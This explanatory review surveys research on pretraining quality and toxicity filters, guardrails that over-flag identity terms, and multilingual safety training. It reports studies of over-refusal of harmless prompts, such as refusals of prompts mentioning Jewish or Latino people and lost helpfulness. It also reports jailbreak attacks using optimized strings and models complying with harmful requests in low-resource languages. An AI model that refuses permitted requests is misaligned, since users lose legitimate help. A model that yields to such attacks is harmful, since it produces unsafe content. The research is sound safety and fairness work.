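The gaps would matter less if low-scoring text were simply bad. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied what quality classifiers actually select. An ideal classifier, trained on equal amounts of reference and web text, would give a document *x* the score

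s(x) = p_ref(x) ÷ (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a document in the reference set and on the web. The score depends on the ratio of the two. A kind of text that makes up 2% of the reference set and 4% of the web gets 0.33. Another kind that makes up only 0.1% of the reference set but 0.02% of the web gets 0.83.

A quality classifier can give good writing in a dialect a low score if the dialect is rarer in the reference set than on the web. If African American English were 0.1% of the web and 0.001% of the reference set, an ideal classifier that could detect only a page's dialect would give pages in it a score of 0.01. Raising the dialect's share of the reference set to 0.1% would raise the score to 0.5. Adding good writing in a dialect to the reference set is thus one way to correct the classifier. Real classifiers only approximate this ideal,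 so a developer would still have to check the retention rates.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with varying strictness. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But with most reference sets, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference text itself, and with two of them, the strictest filters gave worse results than no filter. This means the selected text was not becoming more like the reference set. The researchers argue that the filter gives higher scores to text unlike most of the web, much of which is junk. The benefit came more from removing bad text than from finding especially good text.

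They also tested whether the scores behave like a general measure of quality. If one kind of text is better than another, training on the better kind should help a model even with the worse kind. This was mostly true when the researchers lowered quality artificially by shuffling the words in some documents, but not for the classifier's scores, which seem to reflect style, subject and similarity to common benchmarks. Deas and colleagues point out that those benchmarks are unlikely to contain African American English, so a developer who tunes a filter on them would not notice the harm from losing it.

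Even filters with the same aim can favour different subjects. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), pages about food made up similar shares of unfiltered Romanian and English web text. A filter for educational value increased their share in Romanian, while a similar filter reduced it in English.

### Looser filters

If most of the benefit comes from removing junk, a developer could set a low cutoff and lose much less text from any one group. In the earlier example with bell curves half a point apart, group B's retention rate was 0.27 times A's at a cutoff of 2, but it would be 0.95 times A's at a cutoff of −2. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of public domain and openly licensed text, used a quality classifier this way, with an extremely low cutoff meant only to remove noise.

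Strict filters still have advantages when computing power is limited. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German models learned more from several passes over a small, strictly filtered set than from one pass over a larger, more loosely filtered one. The models were still improving after seven passes.

The advantage of filtering can disappear with enough computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made five filtered versions of a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl, keeping between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained for long enough on the unfiltered sample. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped these models in most cases.

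Mohri and colleagues project that, for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens, models trained on unfiltered text would overtake those trained on text passed through a standard set of filters at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, so most developers will have reason to keep filtering for some time. The researchers judged the models mainly by how well they predicted three collections of fairly clean English text, so whether training without filters also improves a model's command of dialects has yet to be tested.

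## Toxicity filters and guardrails that flag mentions of identity

C4's makers added their word list to keep offensive text out of the corpus. Like every safety filter, it is also a selection rule, because developers don't train on the text it removes. Many newer filters are classifiers. A *toxicity filter* scores text for hate, insults or sexual content, and the developer removes whatever scores above a cutoff. A *guardrail* is a similar classifier that checks users' prompts and a chatbot's answers after release, so the developer can block the unsafe ones.

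The same classifier can filter training data and moderate messages in deployed applications. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* lists the company's Moderation API among the tools that keep harmful content out of its training data. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the model behind that API as a way for outside developers to protect their users and applications. If such a classifier wrongly flags text about a group, a model may learn less about that group, and applications may later block messages from users who mention it.

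Safety filters can also work as intended. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information about weapons of mass destruction from pretraining data. The model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33% relative to chance performance, and the model kept its useful abilities. Hate and toxicity are harder to define, and OpenAI acknowledges that filtering training data alone can't deal with harms that depend on context.

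### An audit of four filters and three guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tests four filters (two word lists and two classifiers) and three guardrails on sentences from 102,727 English web pages in a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. The word lists are Hatebase, which contains mostly slurs, and Shutterstock, which contains mostly sexual terms and was used to filter C4. The classifiers are one that helped clean the Dolma corpus and HateBERT, which was trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails are Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which was released with a safety benchmark.

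The researchers searched the sentences for words about gender and nationality, and looked up named people in the Wikidata database. The table shows the percentage of sentences flagged by each system except HateBERT, which flagged less than 1% for every group.

| Sentences that mention | Hatebase | Shutterstock | Dolma | Llama Guard | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 5.7 | 48.5 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 33.0 | 43.6 |
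| Transgender people | 3.5 | 76.8 | 20.5 | 38.1 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Men | 6.0 | 47.3 | 23.5 | 19.4 | 31.3 | 42.1 |
| Women | 6.0 | 61.4 | 25.5 | 30.1 | 43.3 | 56.5 |
| Non-binary people | 5.4 | 66.9 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Central America | 0.2 | 99.3 | 8.1 | 95.9 | 65.9 | 98.7 |
| Western Europe | 15.1 | 46.4 | 29.0 | 6.5 | 26.9 | 37.9 |

The Shutterstock list and the three guardrails flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as mentions of cisgender people, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. But Hatebase and the Dolma classifier flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones, and Llama Guard and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people less often than mentions of men. Stranisci and colleagues' conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalized groups is therefore broader than their figures support.

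The figures are most extreme for the Central American sentences, 95.9% of which Llama Guard flagged, compared with 26.2% for the other regions combined. But 99.3% of the Central American sentences contained a word from a list of mostly sexual terms, so many of them probably came from pornographic pages or advertisements. A few sites repeating nearly the same sentence could produce this result, and the confidence intervals would not account for the repetition because they treat every sentence as independent.

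The systems often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60, but Llama Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. The Shutterstock list agreed with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard more than Llama Guard did, at about 0.50. This might mean that guardrails react to sexual words whatever the context, or just that both kinds of system detect sexual content. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

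In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven other systems and also found that whether a statement is judged to be hate speech depends heavily on the system. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, those systems agreed more about statements on race, gender and sexual orientation than about statements on class or education. The choice of classifier can therefore change which groups lose data.

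### What the flag rates describe

Stranisci and colleagues say they calculated the identity rates on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Rates from such a sample can rank groups in the wrong order. Suppose a word list flags 1% of ordinary sentences about group X and 2% of those about group Y, while the four filters together flag 1.25% and 4%. Among the flagged sentences, the list's rate is 80% for X and 50% for Y, even though it flags Y twice as often in ordinary text.

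But the published numbers don't fit this description of the sample. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100% for each group. For cisgender mentions they add up to 77.3%, so at least 22.7% of those sentences had no flag. Either the sample included sentences without flags, or the researchers used different cutoffs at different steps.

Either way, the rates are far too high for ordinary text. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail labelled only 1.5% to 4.2% unsafe. The "cisgender" group probably consists mostly of sentences that name a man or a woman, since few writers use the word "cisgender". Sentences with an explicit gender term may differ in subject, and some of those on the open web will be pornography. The audit therefore can't separate the effect of the word "transgender" on the score from the effect of the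 rest of the sentence. Researchers could do so by changing only the identity term and comparing the two scores, as with the paired texts for dialects.

Other evidence suggests that identity terms do cause false alarms. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2025) found that five moderation services incorrectly flagged identity-related speech more often than other speech. The kind of mistake varied by group. The services were more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm or a health matter, and text about non-Christian religions as violent or hateful.

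### How much data a safety filter removes

In an earlier benchmark, *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured removal rates on text that no toxicity filter had selected. They identified the named people in five samples from the same Common Crawl snapshot and counted how many mentions of them each filter would remove. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, gives women's share of the remaining mentions of Western people.

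| Filter | Mentions of Western men removed | Mentions of Western women removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20.6% |
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 20.5% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia as reference) | 15.1% | 12.7% | 21.1% |
| Quality classifier (Reddit-linked pages as reference) | 44.6% | 33.1% | 23.9% |

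The word list flagged women nearly twice as often as men, which supports the direction of the 2026 result. But the retention rates were 95.8% for women and 97.7% for men, so women's share of the data hardly changed. The quality classifiers removed far more text and raised women's share. Developers who want to know how a set of filters changes the make-up of their data should therefore look first at the filters that remove the most text.

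Losses can still be larger than average in one kind of text. Among the removed mentions of Western women, the most common occupation was "pornographic actor", which was not among the five most common for Western women overall. Losses also grow when a filter removes a whole page because of a single word. C4's filter did this, and it removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English.

For a guardrail, the ratio between flag rates matters more than the ratio between retention rates. If a chatbot blocks 4% of harmless messages about one group and 2% of those about another, people who write about the first group are blocked twice as often, even though nearly all messages get through. The same classifier can therefore barely change a group's share of the training data and still give its members noticeably worse service in deployment.

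Quality filters cannot replace safety filters. A quality classifier that used Reddit-linked pages as its reference kept 69% of the sentences that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful, compared with 55% of all sentences.

### What the annotators would keep

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 English sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails had flagged.

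These figures don't estimate how often the systems are wrong, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. One system's flag is more likely to be a false alarm when the others don't flag the same sentence. The researchers also asked the students whether it would be worse to remove a text or to keep it, rather than whether the text was harmful.

The result also depends on how the two students' votes are combined. The students agreed on 85% of the 500 sentences, with a kappa of 0.46. If they voted to remove the same number, each would have voted to remove about 17% of the sentences, and both would have chosen the same sentence in about 9% of cases. About 91% of the sentences would then be kept if removal takes two votes, and about 76% if it takes one.

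The students' reasons are more informative than the percentages. In 76 cases they wanted to keep practical information, such as a sentence the Dolma classifier had flagged about how doctors examine warts. In 54 cases they wanted to preserve a political viewpoint. They were divided on sex work, marking 41 sentences for removal because the text treated sex workers as commodities and 22 for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible. Both sets included advertisements. More annotators would not necessarily settle such cases, because the disagreement is partly about values.

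### Do over-flagging and under-protection share a cause?

A classifier can also fail a group by missing abuse aimed at it. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that this failure and over-flagging both occur because many systems judge a message by its wording rather than by what it does. Judged by wording alone, a reclaimed slur looks like an attack, while an adult's polite request that a child keep their chats secret looks harmless. They add that the two failures tend to affect the same communities.

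HateCheck tests classifiers on sentences that use the same word in hateful and harmless ways. Four older systems classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs correctly, but were almost always right about harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues think the systems had seen many harmless examples of swearing in training and few of reclaimed slurs. If so, filters that remove every page with a slur make the problem worse, because they also remove the examples a better classifier could learn from.

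The evidence that both failures affect the same communities is weaker. The researchers acknowledge that most studies of over-flagging concern dialects of English, while most studies of under-protection concern languages with little data. Much of the evidence on under-protection is also about what chatbots write, and a chatbot can fail for reasons that don't apply to a classifier.

They therefore tested five open systems on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The table shows what percentage of harmless sentences each system flagged and what percentage of implicitly hateful sentences, which contain no slurs or swear words, it missed.

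| System | Harmless flagged: English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script | Hateful missed: English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 60.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8 | 43.9 | 57.7 | 42.1 | 51.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 41.3 | 43.4 | 22.7 | 15.0 | 49.7 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 26.2 | 28.7 | 19.9 | 8.6 | 63.4 | 77.1 |
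| PolyGuard | 60.7 | 69.0 | 56.7 | 0.7 | 15.9 | 40.0 |

Across the 11 languages, the correlation between the false alarm rate and the miss rate was −0.91 for the word list and −0.73 for the toxicity classifier, so languages with more false alarms tended to have fewer missed cases. The word list has no entries for Hindi in Latin script, so it never flags any sentence in it, whether harmless or hateful. If an audit counted only false alarms, this would look like the fairest result in the table.

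Only PolyGuard in Arabic fits the claim that a filter can both miss hateful sentences and over-flag harmless ones in the same language. It missed 15.9% of hateful sentences in Arabic, compared with at most 5.7% in every other language except Hindi, a gap larger than chance would explain. It also flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language. But its highest and lowest false alarm rates across languages differed by 12.3 points, and the researchers calculate that chance alone would produce a gap of about 12.6, so their evidence of over-flagging in Arabic is weak.

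They also measured how well each system ranks hateful sentences above harmless ones, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 51 of 55 combinations of system and language, the system did reliably worse than individual native speakers. Reliance on wording or a poor grasp of the language could explain this. In nine of the languages, the average score rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one, which suggests that poor grasp of the language is part of the problem. In Arabic and Latin-script Hindi, the scores stayed between 0.54 and 0.59. The guardrails' makers also designed them to judge requests to chatbots, which is a different task from detecting hate speech.

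Sabadin and colleagues did not test their proposed remedy, a system that assesses what a message does, so it remains a hypothesis. All three researchers have roles at Tuteliq, a company that develops such systems.

Other work suggests that the two failures can affect different groups. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B refused harmless prompts most often when they mentioned Jewish people (16.3%) or Latino people (11.5%). It also reports that models were often weaker at resisting attacks on disabled people. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) found that guardrails detect openly hateful text well but miss many stereotypes. This fits the idea that guardrails rely on wording, but they may also miss stereotypes because their makers trained them mainly to find toxic content.

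Even if the causes differ, changing a classifier's cutoff for one language reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a developer who reduces false alarms this way has to check how much more abuse gets through. Reducing both errors requires a better scorer, as in the earlier example where the scorer bunched its scores.

### A safety filter that removed more English

Wording is not the only possible basis for a safety filter. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, estimated how each training example would change a model. They started from evidence that harmless-looking examples can make a model easier to talk into unsafe answers. They applied their method to Tülu 3, an open set of 939,343 example answers:

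1. A small model, Qwen3 0.6B, computes a compressed gradient for each example, using only its last four blocks of layers.
2. It does the same for 43,469 unsafe answers from a dataset called SafeRLHF, which the program groups into clusters.
3. Each example gets a score for how closely its gradient matches the nearest cluster.
4. The program removes the 20% of examples with the highest scores.

The team then trained several models on the remaining data and attacked them by adding optimized strings to harmful requests. Compared with training on all the data, this lowered the attacks' success rate from 47.7% to 37.0% for a Qwen model, from 38.0% to 30.3% for a Llama model, and from 48.3% to 41.3% for an Olmo model. When the team instead removed a random fifth of the data, the success rates were 52.0%, 40.0% and 48.0%, respectively.

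The filter also did better than a language model judge that rated each example's safety from 0 to 5, but the judge may be a weaker baseline than it appears. It removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven quite different collections of mathematics, code, tables and science. The judge probably gave most examples the same low score, so the cutoff would have fallen among these tied examples and the program would have chosen at random which of them to remove. If so, only about 5% of the examples scored worse than the tied ones, and roughly three quarters of the judge's removals were random.

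The gradient filter removed English text more often than text in other languages. In WildChat, the part of Tülu 3 made from real chatbot conversations, it removed 18.7% of examples overall. It removed English conversations at 1.46 times this baseline and those in other major languages at 0.26 to 0.65 times, or about 27% of the English conversations and between 5% and 12% of those in the other languages. It therefore kept English conversations at only 0.76 to 0.83 times the rate of the others, around the limit set by the four-fifths rule. (Reddy and colleagues also describe the 1.46 as a comparison with non-English text, but the other figures fit the baseline better.) In Aya, a multilingual collection that is only 6.7% English, the filter also removed English more often, at 1.73 times the baseline.

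The English examples may really do more to weaken a model's safety, perhaps because people use chatbots for different things in English. The researchers suggest that the data in Tülu 3 is unusually clean, which could explain why the other languages did little harm, but not why English did more.

Another possible explanation is that SafeRLHF is in English. Training on English text changes how a model predicts English words, so an English example may resemble the unsafe answers partly because of its language. The small model may also produce less informative gradients in languages it knows poorly. The filter would then favour other languages because similarity to the reference set counts against a text, whereas in a quality classifier it counts in the text's favour. Reddy and colleagues used only one set of unsafe answers. Translating those answers into Spanish or Chinese and rerunning the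 filter would show whether the pattern follows the language of the reference set.

The filter's results on safety data also suggest that similarity to the unsafe answers can be a misleading sign of harm. It removed 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, two collections made to teach models to handle harmful requests. One of the removed examples was a plain refusal to help someone trade illegal pornography. Training on the filtered data still made the models more resistant to attack overall, but a developer using this method on a small language's alignment data would need to check how many refusals it removed.

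Reddy and colleagues say the language pattern contrasts with the findings of *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), but that study's results are mixed. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues trained six small models on 1,000 harmless examples, either in English or translated into one of eight other languages. The table shows how often three of the models then complied with harmful requests in English.

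| Model | Before training | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

English training alone more than doubled Gemma's compliance, so harmless English data can weaken safety too. Hindi training raised compliance the most in two models and lowered it the most in the third, though Hawkins and colleagues suspect the third had simply become worse at answering. The effect also depended on the language of the test. A larger Gemma model trained on Portuguese became slightly more cautious in English, but complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese. Reddy and colleagues attacked their models only in English, so their tests could have missed effects in other languages from the non-English examples their filter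 kept.

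## Whether models behave less safely in languages with little alignment data

Selection rules can leave a language with little alignment data, and many researchers expect models to refuse harmful requests less reliably in such languages. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) make this case to policymakers. They warn that English's dominance in example answers and other training data can reinforce itself. Developers increasingly use language models to write training data and judge answers, and models do both less well in *low-resource languages*, which have little digital text to train on.

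*Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) argues that speakers of low-resource languages face a "dual curse", because models produce more harmful content in their languages and are also less useful for legitimate requests. It reports that harmful output rose from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa and Javanese, while instruction-following fell by 20 percentage points. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, also found weaker safety in these languages, but notes that several of those studies attribute this mainly to pretraining, not alignment.

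The three papers share some evidence, since all of them cite a 2024 study by Shen and colleagues, which tested GPT-4 in 19 languages and is the source of the 1% and 35% figures. Lucas and colleagues also open with an example of GPT-5 producing ethnic slurs in Javanese, but they cite the same study, which predates GPT-5, and later attribute a similar example to GPT-4. Newer models would have to be tested separately, because the study can't establish how they behave.

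### Where the research effort went

Yong, Ermis and colleagues searched the main conferences and workshops on language technology for *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) and collected nearly 300 papers that mention safety. They discarded the 28% that were not about the safety of language models and recorded which languages the rest studied.

| Year | Papers on English only | Papers on other or several languages | Share of the second group |
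|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 14% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 15% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 24% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 23% |

Yong and colleagues describe a widening gap between the number of English-only papers and the number that went beyond English, with the difference growing from 5 papers to 83. However, the share of papers that went beyond English did not fall. Many of those papers covered several languages at once, so few languages got much individual attention. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied.

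The number of papers is only an indirect sign of how much alignment data developers use. Yong and colleagues also looked at 24 highly ranked chatbots whose developers had published reports on them. Twenty of the chatbots supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages. Other developers may have done such work without reporting it.

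### Sixty-one configurations in ten languages

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tests the expectation on newer models. The researchers used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts, most of them harmful, in English and nine other languages, including Javanese and Swahili. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, many of them the smaller and cheaper versions. They ran each model at up to four randomness settings, for 61 configurations in all. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, producing 1.9 million answers, which GPT-5.2 judged for safety.

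A simple count of unsafe answers doesn't show whether the model, the prompt or the language was responsible. The researchers separated these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of questions from the same set of answers. Their version has four main quantities:

- the model's general robustness, which is how reliably it gives safe answers in any language
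- the prompt's difficulty, which is high if many models answer it unsafely
- the difficulty of processing the language, which shifts the results for all prompts in that language
- a gap specific to one prompt in one language, which the other three quantities don't explain

A further term allows a particular model to be unusually strong or weak in a particular language.

Suppose most models handle Swahili well but often give unsafe answers to one Swahili prompt about theft, even though they refuse the same prompt in English. The method would attribute this to the specific gap. The median size of these gaps, in either direction, was 0.46 on a log-odds scale. In the simplest version of the method, a gap of that size would lower a 95% chance of a safe answer to 92%.

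To separate a language's overall effect from the specific gaps, the researchers needed some prompts that were about equally difficult in every language. They used a statistical test to choose 40 of these prompts, called anchors, and checked the method on simulated data. It worked well when some prompts were harder in other languages and some were easier. When half of the prompts were harder and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were wrong, which is worse than picking at random. The method could therefore misjudge a language in which harmful prompts are nearly always harder to refuse.

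For 22 of the 61 configurations, English was the *least* safe of the ten languages. Configurations of the same model behave alike, so counting models is more informative, and English was the least safe language for six of the 16. Using any of the other languages as the reference instead of English gave similar results (19 to 22 configurations). The pattern also appeared on a second set of prompts, which its makers had machine-translated. The researchers can't explain the pattern, but it varied by company, so they suggest companies may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

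Models did show some weaknesses in low-resource languages, including more uncertain answers. The specific gap was larger than the language's overall effect for 44% of prompts in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Large gaps were especially common for physical harms such as theft and weapons.

Knowing only the language of a prompt hardly helps predict whether the answer will be safe. One study measured how well predictions rank safe answers above unsafe ones, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions from each language's average safety scored 0.53, while the full method scored 0.94. When all data from one language was left out, the method still scored 0.875 on that language. It had no answers for estimating the language's effects, so most of its success must have come from knowing the model and the prompt. Models differ a great deal. In one comparison,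 about 3% of answers from a DeepSeek configuration were unsafe, compared with 28% from an xAI configuration.

Developers' reports add little about low-resource languages. *Section 8*, a summary of part of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless response rate of 97.84% for harmful requests, with minimal differences between seven languages. But these were Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, which all have many speakers and plenty of text online. An average can also hide a failure in one language. Yong and colleagues point to Vicuna, an older model that averaged 69.3 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored 18.4 in Bengali.

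### How far safety training carries over

*Transfer* means that alignment in one language, usually English, also changes a model's behaviour in others. If transfer were perfect, the other languages would need no alignment data of their own.

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured transfer by training Gemma 2 9B to refuse harmful requests in English and several other languages, then testing it in a language they had left out. They repeated this with a different language left out each time. The table shows the share of MultiJail prompts that the model answered unsafely.

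| Language left out | Before training | After training on the others |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 13.0% | 7.3% |
| Korean | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| Afrikaans | 4.4% | 2.9% |
| Hungarian | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Nepali | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Average | 10.1% | 3.9% |

A model can become safer in a language without any new safety data in it. Unsafe answers fell by 79% in Nepali and 44% in Bengali. Miao and colleagues also give results for training that included Bengali, but those start from an unsafe rate of 20.3% instead of 13.0%. The two sets of figures therefore don't seem comparable, and it is unclear how much the missing data would have added. The training also changed only the 0.46% of the model's parameters that the researchers had linked to refusals, so ordinary training may transfer differently.

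Giving each language the same amount of new safety data does not make a model equally safe in all of them. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, translated 100 English preference pairs about safety into six languages with Google Translate, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on all 700 pairs using several methods. The table shows the share of unsafe answers on MultiJail.

| Training | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
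|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6% | 20.3% | 16.8% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 6.4% | 3.2% | 2.5% | 15.9% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| MPO | 2.2% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 4.8% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

Direct preference optimization made the model safer in Chinese and Arabic than in English, but hardly changed its behaviour in Swahili. MPO, the researchers' own method, got much better results from the same pairs. Like CM-Align, which selects preference pairs by comparing them with English answers, it uses English as a reference. For each pair, the program calculates

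G = (average log-probability per token of the safe answer) − (average log-probability per token of the unsafe answer)

A higher G means that the model leans more strongly towards the safe answer. Before training, Llama's average G was 1.58 in English but only 0.04 in Bengali and 0.05 in Swahili. MPO reduces the difference by minimizing

(β × G in the other language − G in English)²

where β is a scaling constant and the English value comes from the original model. A second part of the training objective keeps the model's internal representations of English prompts nearly unchanged.

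Even after MPO, unsafe answers were about five times as common in Bengali and Swahili as in English. The added data was equal across languages, but Meta had already given the model safety training, and Zhao and colleagues note that Meta did not officially support any of the six other languages.

Safety training can also fail to transfer between languages with plenty of data. In *AI Safety Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of English and Italian, training on English safety examples sometimes failed to make models safer in Italian and made some models worse. Training on both languages was repeatedly less effective than other remedies, so adding Italian data was not a reliable solution either. Changing the instructions in the prompt was generally effective.

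### Lost helpfulness on harmless requests

The second half of the "dual curse" concerns legitimate requests. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) studied how much helpfulness models lose through safety training, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). GPT-5-mini compared each model's answers with those of a version without safety training, and the study defined the loss as the win rate of the version without it.

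Versions of four released models, modified so that they no longer refused requests, stood in for models without safety training. The table shows how much higher the cost was, on average, in five other languages than in English.

| Model | All answers | Only pairs of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +19.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10.9 points | +8.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.6 points | −0.4 points |
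| Qwen3 32B | −10.3 points | −5.9 points |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces helpfulness more in other languages than in English, but their figures show this clearly for only two of the four models. For Qwen3, they attribute the smaller loss of helpfulness to safety training having less effect outside English. For Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, safety training reduced unsafe answers by similar amounts in every language but reduced helpfulness more outside English. A developer who measured only refusals of harmful requests would miss this difference.

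The team also compared two versions of Qwen3 8B in a more controlled experiment. Both learned from the same 60,000 multilingual examples. One then got 20,000 English safety examples, and the other got 20,000 ordinary examples in six languages. The version without safety data had a win rate against the other of 57.9% in English and 39.5% to 43.8% in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai. English safety data therefore made the model less helpful in English but not in the other four languages, which suggests the added caution transferred only weakly.

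The comparison has two limitations. It measures lost helpfulness, so it doesn't show how well refusals of harmful requests transferred. The two versions also differed in their mix of languages, because the ordinary examples were multilingual and the safety examples were all in English.

### Is thin alignment data the cause?

Weak language ability, badly translated test prompts and limited alignment data can all make a model look less safe in a particular language. A model that doesn't understand a harmful request may give a confused answer, and researchers have to decide how to count it. Zhao and colleagues counted an answer as safe only if it was a meaningful refusal, so irrelevant answers counted as unsafe.

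*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, gives an example of this problem. The model AfriqueQwen gave a harmful answer to an English question about self-harm. When the researchers asked in Twi, it produced a garbled Bible citation for one wording and repeated a single word for another. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, all three answers would count as unsafe, although only the English one contained harmful advice.

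Language ability varies less in some newer models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports scores for four Claude models that range from 87.0% to 98.5% in Yoruba and from 97.4% to 99.5% in German. The highest-scoring model scores only one point lower in Yoruba than in German, so weak language ability is a less likely explanation for any safety gap between the two languages in that model. The difference is larger in the other three models, up to about 10 points.

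Translation errors explain some extreme results but not the general pattern. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, native speakers checked 945 MultiJail prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found notable problems in 106 (11%). One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". Such errors were unusually common among the prompts with the largest specific gaps, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in those gaps. Well-translated prompts can also be poor tests. The native speakers examined 30 that had extreme gaps, and in 12 they found an idea foreign to the local culture or wording that seemed less threatening there.

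Errors in translated training data are a separate possible cause. Hawkins and colleagues found that training on harmless examples changed models' safety by different amounts in different languages. They also found that 17% of their Irish translations were inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. Among the other languages, accuracy had no clear relationship with the effect on safety.

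To isolate the effect of alignment data, researchers have to change the data and keep the model, training method and test the same. Yoon and colleagues' comparison of two versions of Qwen3 8B comes closest, but they changed only the amount of English safety data. Miao and colleagues added safety data in other languages, and Zhao and colleagues added equal amounts in every language. None of these experiments compared different amounts of safety data in a single low-resource language.

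Other evidence suggests that more data of the same kind may help less in low-resource languages. *LSR* (2026), which introduces a safety test for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that reinforcement learning from human preferences reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. Lucas and colleagues offer a possible reason. They report that reward models pick the better of two answers only 49% to 50% of the time in low-resource languages. If a reward model's choices are no better than chance, collecting more prompts for it to score will not help.

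Data quality can also matter more than quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which 40,000 carefully filtered Hindi examples aligned a model at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

Having little alignment data in a language probably contributes to unsafe behaviour, since adding safety data usually reduces that behaviour. But the results from Nepali and Swahili show that safety data in the language itself is sometimes unnecessary and sometimes not enough. A developer who removes most of a language's web text may therefore be unable to make up for it later with alignment data. How much safety training transfers between languages also matters to developers deciding how much data each language should get.

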